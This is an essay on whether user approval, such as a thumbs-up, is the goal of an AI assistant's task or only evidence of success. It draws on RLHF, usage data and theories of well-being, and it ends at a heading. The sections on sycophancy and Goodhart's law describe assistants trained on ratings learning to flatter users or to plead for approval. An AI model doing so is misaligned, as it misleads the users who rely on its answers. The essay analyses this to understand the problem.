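# When User Approval Is the Goal and When It Is Only Evidence of Success

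## Approval, satisfaction and success

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, draft documents, write software and make conversation. Their developers judge them partly by user approval, meaning signs that people liked the response, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating, a preference for one answer over another, or a return visit. Developers also use some of these signs in training, so approval affects both what the assistants do and how well they appear to do it. How much weight approval deserves depends on the task.

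A man asks an assistant for a joke about penguins, laughs at it, and taps the thumbs-up. A bakery owner asks for a contract with her flour supplier, finds the draft clear and thorough, and also taps the thumbs-up. But her local courts don't enforce the kind of clause it uses for late-delivery compensation, so she will lose if she ever has to rely on it. The developer's records show the same click for both responses, even though only the joke did what it was meant to do.

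The approval signal is the observable sign that a user liked a response, here the click. Satisfaction is the user's actual state of being pleased, which the click may or may not reflect accurately. A response succeeds if it does its job, and the standard of success is whatever makes it true that it did. For the joke, satisfaction is constitutive, because success consists wholly or largely in the user being amused. For the contract, approval is evidential. The contract succeeds if it protects the baker against a supplier who delivers late, and the baker's approval is fallible evidence that it does.

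### The two gaps

Even where success consists of satisfying the user, the signal of satisfaction can be inaccurate, a problem called here the reporting gap. People tap a button by accident or out of politeness. The man on the train might have laughed, put his phone away and left no signal. A user may return because the last answer delighted them, or because it did not work and they are trying again. A choice between two answers shows which one a person liked better, but not whether they liked either.

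When approval is only evidence of success, the reporting gap remains, and there is a second gap between satisfaction and success. The baker's click accurately reflected that she was pleased, but she was mistaken. This success gap also runs the other way, since a client who hears that her claim is hopeless may leave annoyed even though she was well served.

Suppose that clicks match satisfaction 90% of the time, that satisfaction matches success 80% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. A click then agrees with success in 74% of cases: 72% in which neither error occurs, and 2% in which both occur and cancel out. Measuring satisfaction perfectly would raise the figure only to 80%. For the joke, where satisfaction is success, it would raise the figure to 100%. Better surveys and buttons can therefore solve the whole problem for tasks like the joke, but only part of it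 for tasks where a satisfied user may not have succeeded. Most disagreement about the value of approval is about which tasks have both kinds of error, how common the errors are, and what a developer can do about them.

### A test for telling the cases apart

To tell whether user approval is the goal of a task or only evidence of success, one can imagine changing the other facts while the user stays equally satisfied, and ask whether success changes.

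The joke did what the man wanted because it amused him. That would be true even if the joke were a hundred years old, professional comedians thought it feeble and penguins didn't behave as it describes. If it had left him cold, it would have failed him, even if every comedian admired it.

The result is different for the contract. If the baker's business were somewhere that courts enforce the clause, the same draft would be a good contract instead of a bad one, even though she would be exactly as pleased with it as before.

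The contract can fail the baker even if she stays satisfied for good. If the supplier never delivers late, she loses nothing and never learns of the flaw, but she still lacks the protection she asked for, much like the owner of a smoke alarm with a dead battery in a house that never burns. Later feedback, such as her fury if she loses in court, is usually better evidence about a contract, but even long-run satisfaction is evidence of success rather than the standard for it.

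The test sorts requests by what the user wants the response for, and genre is a poor guide to that. If the man on the train wants his joke for a wedding speech, his own amusement no longer determines whether it succeeds. He could find the joke just as funny, and it might still fail with a different set of guests. The test doesn't supply a standard of success to someone who has none. It draws out a judgement that the person applying it already holds. Different theories of well-being lead to different judgements, because they disagree about whether a person's good lies in pleasure, fulfilled desires or something else.

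### How approval enters training

Developers first train a language model to predict which words come next in very large collections of text. The result is fluent, but it tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contained, harmful ones included. Further training has to make it useful, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out its simplest form in four steps:

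1. People compare several responses to the same request and rank them by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
2. Where several people have ranked the same responses, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score, including responses that no human has seen.
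4. The assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Some newer methods skip the last two steps and train on the comparisons directly. In either version, no court reviews the baker's contract. If the people comparing drafts prefer ones that sound authoritative, the assistant will learn to write that way. Whether a judge would enforce the drafts affects what it learns only as far as those people can tell.

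Those people are often annotators, whom the developer pays to judge responses. The developer chooses them, sometimes for their expertise, and gives them written instructions and a criterion. It can also check their work. Coyne describes comparing it with model answers that the designers wrote, and measuring how much annotators agree with one another. A user who taps a thumbs-up, by contrast, has no instructions and may be reacting to the answer's accuracy, tone or speed.

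An annotator is also judging a response to somebody else's request. The joke succeeds if it amuses the man on the train, and an annotator who laughs at it is only predicting that he will. Annotator approval is therefore evidence even in tasks where user satisfaction constitutes success. With the contract, an annotator may be a better judge than the user, since an annotator who is a commercial lawyer could spot the bad clause that the baker missed.

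OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trials in which a small number of users try a model before its release while the company tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. User ratings can also serve as a training reward, as they did in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days.

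OpenAI's reward signals cover user approval, but also correctness, safety and adherence to the company's written specification of how its models should behave. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that developers now also train on synthetic text generated from such specifications, though human feedback remains central. They add that most human preference datasets capture what people want in the short term, which is a poor match for tasks whose results arrive later.

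### Sycophancy and Goodhart's law

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the case warrants. Agreeing with the baker that her compensation clause looks watertight is sycophantic only if the clause has gaps. Sharma and colleagues describe the behaviour as putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. OpenAI also counts validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Sycophancy matters here because it raises satisfaction while leaving success unchanged or lowering it.

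Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone makes it a target. If a developer has never trained an assistant on ratings, the assistant's thumbs-up rate may be a fair guide to quality, because it gets thumbs-ups mainly by giving good answers. Once the developer trains the assistant to raise that rate, the training reinforces anything that gets a thumbs-up, including flattery and a confident tone. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is informative. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, so training on it pushes towards agreement.

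The law also applies to jokes. An assistant could learn to plead for a thumbs-up after each joke, which would raise its ratings without amusing anyone. But with jokes, training can exploit only the reporting gap, between the rating and the user's actual satisfaction. With contracts, it can also exploit the success gap, between satisfaction and success, which leaves users sincerely pleased with poor work.

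### How common each kind of task is

OpenAI publishes figures on what people ask ChatGPT for. Each month, a language model sorts a sample of one million consumer messages by topic, and no human reads them. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives the shares for September 2026, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five seeks information. OpenAI does not sort messages by their standard of success, so the last column below does this roughly, by applying the fixed-satisfaction test to requests typical of each topic.

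| Topic | Share of messages | Typical requests | Can success change while satisfaction stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | Usually |
| Writing | 21.4% | Editing, personal messages, translation, summaries, fiction | Usually, though seldom for fiction that the user wants for pleasure |
| Seeking information | About 20% | Looking things up | Yes |
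| Images and other media | 8.8% | Making pictures | Depends on who the picture is for |
| Technical help | 4.6% | Programming, mathematics, data analysis | Yes |
| Self-expression, other and unknown | About a sixth, by subtraction | Personal reflection, role-play, unclassifiable messages | Disputed or unclear |

Requests for guidance, information and technical help make up a little over half of all messages, and in most of them the user can be pleased with a wrong answer. The same is true of some writing requests, since a translation can read well but misstate the original.

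Requests where satisfaction is plainly the goal are harder to find in the data. An earlier OpenAI study, from 2025, used finer categories. According to the United Nations University (UNU), it found that games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. OpenAI also sorted the messages by intent, classing 49% as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing, which means the user shares views or feelings and wants neither information nor action. Even the 11% is an uncertain guide, because people can disagree about what makes a good reply to someone's feelings. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the older figures do not exactly match the new ones, because OpenAI has enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months.

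All these numbers probably understate how common evidential tasks are, because they leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says that business and technical uses are likely underrepresented as a result. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something, and a colleague or customer often has to rely on the result.

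People use Claude for a similar mix of purposes, but with more technical work. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations in its chat and Cowork products by what the assistant produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work together made up about a sixth.

Only 32.2% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026 concerned work, down from 51.6% in July 2024, but pleasing the user is not the whole point of the rest. Anthropic finds that when Claude's users turn from work to personal matters at the weekend, emotional support makes up a larger share of use, but so do medical questions and investment advice. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, in *Health Check*, report that people using Microsoft's Copilot on their phones talk about health more than anything else. Creative writing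 comes closer to having the user's approval as its goal. More than 80% of it on Claude is personal, mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. The 13% done for work is largely video scripts, screenplays and speeches, which have to please an audience other than the user.

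## The view that the user's satisfaction is success

Most people who ask Claude for fan fiction or poetry want it for themselves, so a response they enjoy has succeeded. A bolder view holds that a response to any request succeeds to the extent that it satisfies the user. The argument is that an assistant works for its user, so its job is to make the user better off, and how well off people are depends on how their lives feel or seem to them. A response that satisfies the user has therefore done its job.

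*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the first premise when it defines an advanced assistant as one that plans and acts on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. It adds that assistants must also respond to the needs of developers and society, so pleasing the user can't be all that matters. The premise about what makes people better off is more contentious, and philosophers have argued over it since long before AI assistants existed.

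### Theories of well-being

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, divides theories of welfare into three families. Mental-state theorists hold that people are well off to the extent that they have certain states of mind, such as pleasure. Preference-satisfaction theorists, often called desire theorists, hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, education and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

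Hedonism, the simplest mental-state theory, holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. For a hedonist, the laugh itself benefited the man on the train, whatever else was true of the joke. The bakery owner's contract is a harder case, because hedonists count later feelings too. If her supplier delivers late and she loses in court, her distress will probably outweigh the pleasure she took in the draft. If he always delivers on time, a hedonist must conclude that the unenforceable clause did her no harm. Anyone who thinks she still lacked something worth having has a reason to doubt hedonism.

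A hedonist should also be careful with the thumbs-up. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring welfare as the sum of a person's momentary pleasures, but people are bad at judging that total from memory. In a 2003 trial by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, doctors prolonged some patients' colonoscopies by a few milder minutes at the end. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, although the extra minutes were uncomfortable too. A rating at the end of a long conversation could mislead in the same way. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, rejects Kahneman's measure for other reasons. He argues that happiness is ambiguous and that economists should keep measuring welfare by preference satisfaction.

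Desire theories, in Fumagalli's account, count a desire as satisfied when the thing desired happens, even if the person feels nothing as a result. So they don't imply that a user who feels satisfied has been well served. The baker wanted a contract that would protect her and doesn't have one, so her desire is unsatisfied however pleased she feels. The man wanted to be amused, and he was. Desire theorists can therefore agree that his pleasure made the joke a success, but only because pleasure was what he wanted from it.

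The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner offers the account of well-being that best suits this view. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he identifies well-being with authentic happiness. People are happy, in his sense, when they find their lives satisfying and judge that their lives are going well by their own standards. Their happiness is authentic if they know the facts that would matter to that judgement, and if their standards are their own and did not come from manipulation or indoctrination. Sumner was writing about whole lives, so the account has to be stretched somewhat to apply to a single answer. It gives the user more authority than an objective list does, since nobody else sets the standards. But the baker's satisfaction fails the condition about facts, because she would no longer be satisfied if she knew what the local courts do.

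Objective-list theorists give the user the least authority. On their view, a student who enjoys an evening with an AI tutor but learns nothing has missed a good that the tutor was there to provide, even if she never wanted to learn. But many lists include enjoyment, so an objective-list theorist can accept that a joke succeeds if the listener enjoys it. People who disagree about what makes a life go well can therefore agree about the joke, so the satisfaction view is much safer for entertainment than for contracts or tutoring.

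### The user as the authority on enjoyment

Economists also argue from consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own choices should decide what producers make. One reason for this is that consumers know things about themselves that nobody else does. A comedian can explain why the penguin joke is weak, but can't correct the man's report that it amused him. That report covers everything that matters when the task is to amuse him, but the baker's report that she likes her contract covers much less of what matters in her case.

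People can more easily know what they enjoy than predict it. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes a study in which participants said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written as on one labeled as human-written. A developer who asked them what they wanted would have learned something different from one who watched what they did. Both kinds of evidence come from the readers, so the mismatch doesn't show that a critic knows better than they do what they enjoy. But a developer who defers to users still has to decide which kind of evidence to follow.

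### Whether a joke has to deserve its laugh

The case for entertainment becomes stronger if amusing people is all there is to being funny. Philosophers call a property response-dependent when having it consists in producing a certain response in people. Funniness is a standard example, and there are at least three ways to spell it out:

- A joke is funny for a person if it amuses that person.
- A joke is funny if it tends to amuse normal people in normal conditions.
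- A joke is funny if it merits amusement, that is, if amusement is a fitting response to it.

On the simplest version, the man on the train can't be wrong about whether the joke was funny for him. The version about normal people allows for error, since he may have been drunk or in an unusually good mood. The claim about merit is the real rival to the satisfaction view, because if a joke has to merit amusement, a whole audience could laugh at one that isn't funny or sit in silence through one that is. Merit here doesn't mean moral merit, since a cruel joke can be wrong to laugh at and still be funny, as the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson point out.

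David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the classic attempt to hold both that beauty depends on people's feelings and that some judgments of it are better than others. Hume accepts that a feeling, unlike a belief, can't be false, but he thinks it absurd to rank a minor poet such as John Ogilby with Milton, whatever some readers feel. He therefore gives more weight to the feelings of good critics, who have sound sense and fine perception, have practised and compared many works, and have freed themselves of prejudice. Where such critics agree, their verdict is the standard of taste. Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

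The story supports the idea that experts notice things in a work that other people miss, but it doesn't show that the people who enjoyed the wine didn't really enjoy it. Hume also allows for harmless differences of temperament and age. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no critic can call any of these preferences a mistake. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asks why other people, who already like what they like, should care what ideal critics prefer. He answers that such critics are good guides to works that would reward people more than the ones they enjoy now. On this view, the critic's verdict is a prediction about what the user could enjoy, and the user can still reject it.

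So the satisfaction view of entertainment can still be true even if how funny a joke is depends on its merit. The man asked for a joke because he wanted to laugh. If he laughed at a joke that didn't deserve it, he still got what he wanted, even though the joke was poor.

### Satisfaction that rests on a mistake

The best-known objection to mental-state theories comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. If they are right to refuse, something matters besides how a life feels from the inside.

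Defenders of hedonism reply that people may refuse the machine out of attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in one and could leave. When told nothing about their real lives, a little under half chose to stay. This weakens the argument from people's refusals, although about as many chose reality without knowing whether it would be pleasant.

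An assistant that praises every chapter of a bad novel does what the experience machine would do, on a smaller scale. It gives a user who wanted to write well only the feeling of having done so. The thought experiment is a weaker objection when the user wants a joke, since a joke heard inside the machine amuses as much as one heard outside it. But the objection still applies to some entertainment. A chess player who beats an assistant may enjoy the win just as much if the assistant lost on purpose, but most players would feel cheated if they found out.

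Adaptive preferences raise a different problem. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. People who have had to live with little may likewise come to want little and report being content. Fumagalli lists adaptation among the ways people can come to prefer options that harm them. If assistants handle someone's language badly, that person might get used to clumsy answers and give a thumbs-up to one that an English speaker would reject. The click would be sincere, but a developer who took it as proof of success would have no reason to improve the service.

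A preference isn't discredited just because it came from adaptation, since every acquired taste involves adaptation. Elster separates preferences that people deliberately cultivate from those that shift without their noticing. Someone who trains herself to like opera has adapted, and so has someone who reads so much AI fiction that its habits start to seem natural. Both may enjoy themselves fully. But if the fiction reader would be sorry to learn how her taste had changed, Sumner could doubt that her satisfaction was authentic.

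False belief can also add to the enjoyment of fiction itself. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg tested this in *Bot or not* (2026). In an early version of the study, 1,498 adults each read a story by either a person or an AI. Half were told that a person wrote it and half that ChatGPT did. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing, but they gave higher ratings on both counts when they believed the author was human. According to the Chinese newspaper 新京报, in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), the published version had 1,682 readers and six stories, three by people and three AI versions of them. Three pairs of stories are too few to compare AI and human fiction in general, but the effect of the label is easier to trust because it came from changing only what readers believed. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg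 Research Finds* (2026) similarly reports that people found AI-assisted writing less authentic and less enjoyable even when the content was identical.

If a reader enjoys a story more because they wrongly believe a human wrote it, a hedonist considers that extra enjoyment as good as any other. Someone who asks an assistant for a story knows where it came from, so this mistake matters mainly when people pass AI writing on to others.

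### Informed satisfaction

Defenders of the view can answer all these cases by saying that only informed and authentic satisfaction counts. Sumner considers a woman who has been happy for years with a partner who was deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years went badly, or that he was good company anyway. Sumner leaves that judgment to her. A reader who learns that an AI wrote her favourite story can likewise feel that the pleasure was hollow, or go on liking it.

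Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of the preference theory that differ in how much people have to know. Welfare might consist in satisfying people's actual preferences, the informed preferences they can form with accurate information and some reflection, or the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. He defends the informed version. Preference theorists hold that welfare consists in satisfying the right preferences, whereas Hausman has defended an evidential account on which preferences only indicate welfare.

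Under the ideal version, the man on the train would have complete information, so he would already know the joke's punchline and might not laugh. Some theorists avoid this problem by asking what his fully informed self would want for him as he actually is, and that self could well want him to hear the joke. The informed version is simpler, but somebody still has to decide which facts a user must know. Fumagalli thinks the amount of information required can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. Critics reply that any such requirement depends on a prior judgement about what is good for people, which the theory was meant to supply.

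On any version of this reply, success is how satisfied users would be if they knew the relevant facts. A thumbs-up shows how satisfied they are given what they believe now, so it is only evidence of success, and it misleads whenever a missing fact would change their minds. The man's thumbs-up is nearly conclusive because few facts about the penguin joke would make him wish he hadn't laughed, but the baker's is weak evidence, since she would change her mind if she learned one fact about the local courts. To find out what an informed baker would think, a developer has to ask someone who knows the law, and so loses much of the advantage of deferring to the user. Acting on that answer when the actual baker disagrees can also be paternalistic.

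### What general and expert readers prefer in AI writing

If a reader's enjoyment is the aim, an expert's dislike of a story shouldn't count against it. General and expert readers disagree about AI writing, at least when it comes from an ordinary model following instructions. The most detailed comparison is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). They asked 28 writers, mostly from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs), for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. They gave the same instructions and sample passages to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works.

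The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. None of the writers judged their own work. For some pairs, readers chose the better-written passage, and for others they saw the original author's text and chose the passage closer to its style.

| Readers and question | AI chosen, ordinary models | AI chosen, fine-tuned models |
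|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers: which is better written? | About 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers: which is closer in style? | About 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is closer in style? | About 51% | 80% |

The figures for ordinary models are calculated from the study's odds ratios, and those for fine-tuned models are its predicted probabilities. With ordinary models, trained writers mostly chose the human passage, while general readers leaned towards the AI one on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin.

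General readers also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement on the quality of the ordinary models' passages was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes. Carelessness would also produce low agreement. Showing readers the same pair twice would help distinguish the two explanations, because a reader with stable tastes should make the same choice both times.

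Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, looked at the reasons the 28 writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The writers talked more about a narrator's point of view, a character's inner life and what an image contributed to the theme. This study uses the same passages and expert judges as the earlier one, so it helps explain the disagreement but isn't independent evidence for it.

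In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a similar split with a different method. They took 1,471 stories from five existing datasets, with ratings from 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each, such as sentence length, coherence and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and noted which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in feeling. But critics and lay readers had rated different collections of stories, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

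Experts don't always have the same complaint about newer models. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean literature majors ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work, with two points for first place and one for second. Human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge out of a possible 80. GPT-5.2's poems averaged 26.2 without guidance and 45.0 when the researchers guided the model on form, though a poem can read as human and still bore its reader.

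Few of these comparisons asked about enjoyment. A reader can judge one passage better written and still enjoy another more. Appel, Malecki and colleagues came closer to measuring enjoyment when they had 380 people read either a ChatGPT story or one by a student. Readers found the stories equally entertaining but felt less absorbed in the AI ones, the opposite of what Sears and Weisberg found. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories came out slightly ahead, but the study had too few readers and stories to show much about readers in general.

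If better studies confirmed that general readers enjoy AI stories that experts dislike, developers would have reason to think experts are a poor guide to what will please general readers. The studies wouldn't show that the general readers were mistaken, because finding a cliché in a story doesn't show that its reader was bored. General readers may also be a poor guide to one another's tastes. If readers choose the AI passage 57% of the time, they choose the human one 43% of the time, and a model that always wrote for the majority would disappoint many people, even judged only by their own enjoyment.

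The disagreement could still matter to readers who care only about pleasure if experts notice early what others tire of later. A cliché that passes unnoticed in one 450-word passage may grate by the tenth story. The effect of fine-tuning gives this some support. The trained writers judged AI passages more favourably once the model had lost many of its stock phrases, which suggests they had been reacting partly to particular faults rather than to AI writing in general. A direct test would follow general readers through months of such stories and see whether their preferences moved towards those of the experts. If they did, a reader's first thumbs-up would be weak evidence of lasting enjoyment, and an expert's opinion might predict it better.

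## The view that approval is never more than evidence

If a reader's first thumbs-up may not predict lasting enjoyment, a developer has to treat it only as evidence, even when the goal is just to please the reader. A more general view holds that, in every task, a user's approval never makes a response good and can only indicate that it is good for some other reason.

The fullest defence of this view comes from welfare economics, where preference plays the role of approval. When economists weigh a policy's costs and benefits, they typically infer people's preferences from what they would pay for its effects, and assume that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. People often want things for reasons other than self-interest, and false beliefs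 can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But economists can still use preferences as evidence of what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, adds that this works whichever theory of welfare is true, so a hedonist and an objective-list theorist could both use the same evidence.

### Whether the view covers jokes

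The philosopher Richard Kraut asks whether getting what we want is good for us simply because we wanted it, even if the desire was rational and well informed. One way to test this is to imagine that someone's desires change and everything else stays the same. If the bakery owner stopped caring about late deliveries, a contract that protected her against them would still be good for her business. The penguin joke, by contrast, could only amuse the man on the train.

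The evidential view can accommodate the joke, because amusement is different from approval. Hausman thinks enjoyment obviously contributes to well-being, so he can say that the man's amusement was good for him, and that his preference for the joke and his thumbs-up were evidence of it. The view is therefore right about approval signals in every task, including jokes. It would be wrong only if it also denied that success can consist in satisfaction, and Hausman's argument doesn't depend on that denial.

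### Three conditions on a rating

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions under which Hausman would take people's choices as evidence of what is good for them:

1. They have true beliefs about the options open to them.
2. They are competent judges of what benefits them.
3. They are choosing with their own benefit in mind.

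Someone who drinks water laced with arsenic may not know what arsenic is, so we can't infer from her choice whether the drink is good for her. Or she may know, and drink it to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. A smoker who knows he would be better off quitting, but smokes out of weakness of will, isn't acting for his own benefit either.

The baker's thumbs-up rests on a false belief that the courts will enforce her clause. She also knows of only one option, because she saw only one draft. Showing her a second draft would help only if she could tell which one a judge would uphold.

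A user may not be competent to judge an answer even when she has no false beliefs about it. A student who has just read a clear explanation, for example, may misjudge whether she could now solve the problem alone. Moods can also affect a user's judgment. Hersch cites experiments from the 1980s in which people reported being happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copying machine, receiving a chocolate bar or watching the German football team win. If such small things can affect how people judge their whole lives, they can probably affect how users judge an answer.

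People rate answers for many reasons besides their own benefit. A user may disapprove of an answer because she is angry with the company. A paid annotator rates answers to someone else's request, so her rating is good evidence only if she cares more about that person's benefit than about finishing the batch.

Hausman's account also concerns choices, and a rating is barely a choice. Economists tend to trust what people choose over what they say, because people have to live with what they choose. A thumbs-up has no such consequence, since the user keeps the same answer whichever button she taps. Signing the contract or paying for another month of the assistant is closer to the evidence economists use. Higher stakes may make the baker read more carefully, but they won't give her any legal knowledge.

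### How much one approval is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how strongly approval indicates that an answer is good. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's answers are good, and that users approve of 90% of the good answers and 60% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they approve of 630 good ones and 180 bad ones, or 810 in all. The probability that an approved answer is good is therefore 630/810, or about 78%, which is only eight percentage points higher than it was before the approval.

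A lack of approval is more informative in this example. Users withhold approval from 70 good answers and 120 bad ones, so an answer they don't approve of has only a 37% chance of being good.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two approval rates. The odds that an answer is good start at 7 to 3. Multiplying them by the ratio, 90/60, gives 3.5 to 1, which is again 78%. If users approve of bad answers as often as good ones, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. In the table, only the approval rate for bad answers varies.

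| Bad answers that users approve of | Chance that an approved answer is good | Chance that an answer without approval is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 21% |
| 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 69% | 82% |

In the last row, users like bad answers slightly more than good ones, as they might if the bad ones were more flattering, so approval is weak evidence that an answer is bad.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. At the rates in the original example, if five users independently approved of the same answer, the chance that it was good would rise to 95%. But five bakers who know nothing about the local courts will all miss the same bad clause, so their five approvals are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

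Approval rates for whole models can mislead in the same way. The assistant in the example wins approval for 81% of its answers. A better assistant, with 80% good answers and the same approval rates as the first for good and bad answers, would win approval for 84%. A third assistant might give only 70% good answers but be charming enough that users approve of 80% of its bad ones. Its overall approval rate would be 87%, the highest of the three. Training a model on approval can raise the approval rate for its bad answers.

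### Showing that preferences are reliable

Developers and economists seldom know these rates. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being, or are in some other sense the best evidence we have.

A thumbs-up may be the best evidence a developer has of an answer's success only because it is the only evidence, and it may still be weak. Showing that it is reliable requires comparing it with an independent measure of success. This is difficult for welfare in general, because people who disagree about what welfare is will also disagree about how to measure it. It is easier for software and contracts, because a developer can run the code or have lawyers check a sample of drafts, and then estimate how often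 users approve of good and bad work. Developers can therefore meet Sarch's demand for many tasks, but they have to do so separately for each kind, because users who judge recipes well may judge contracts poorly.

Hausman thinks economists can recognise good judges without a theory of welfare by appealing to platitudes, meaning things that nearly everyone accepts about what makes people better or worse off, such as that illness is bad for them. Hersch objects that economists don't need to consult people's preferences when a platitude already settles what is good for them, and have no platitude to check people's judgment against when none applies.

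Hersch suggests a repair on Hausman's behalf, in which economists use the clear cases to learn which kinds of situation people judge well, and then trust people's preferences in similar situations that no platitude covers. His examples of unclear cases range from whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester to whether the law should require people to have health insurance. A developer could reason the same way. Users plainly know when a reply is longer than they wanted, so it seems safe to trust them on whether they prefer paragraphs or bullet points. It is a much bigger step to trust them on how bluntly an assistant should have warned them about a job offer.

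### When measures disagree

Hersch's main objection remains even if the repair works. The platitudes that support relying on preferences also support relying on other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction. When the measures conflict, Hausman's account gives no reason to follow preferences over the others.

Hersch gives the example of the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that income and happiness are much less closely related across countries and over time than within a country. Other economists dispute this finding, but if Easterlin is right, a government that measures well-being by income will care more about growth than one that measures it by reported happiness.

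His other example is Kahneman's finding that patients' memory of a colonoscopy did not match the pain they felt during it. In a 1996 study, patients' preferences correlated with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67), but hardly at all with how long the procedure lasted (0.03). Ranking procedures by total pain could therefore contradict patients' own preferences.

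Developers face such a conflict when thumbs-ups favour one version of a model and expert grades favour another. Thumbs-ups are cheaper to collect, but that doesn't make them better evidence. Hersch makes the same point about preferences. They may be easy to measure, and governments may have reason to respect them for the sake of people's autonomy, but neither advantage makes them a more accurate measure of well-being. He concludes that policy-makers must commit to a theory of well-being, decide on practical grounds alone, or stop trying to promote well-being through policy. *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* argues similarly against several attempts to do without a theory, including Hausman's.

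The objection is much weaker when a developer knows what a response is for. Hersch's policy-makers can't rank their measures because they have declined to say what well-being is. The baker and her lawyer can agree that a contract should hold up in court without agreeing about well-being, and the lawyer's opinion is a better predictor than her click of whether it will hold up. But people disagree about what makes a good reply to someone's feelings. If users and therapists rate such a reply differently, calling both ratings evidence won't settle which to follow, because they may disagree about what the ratings are evidence of.

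### Assistance games

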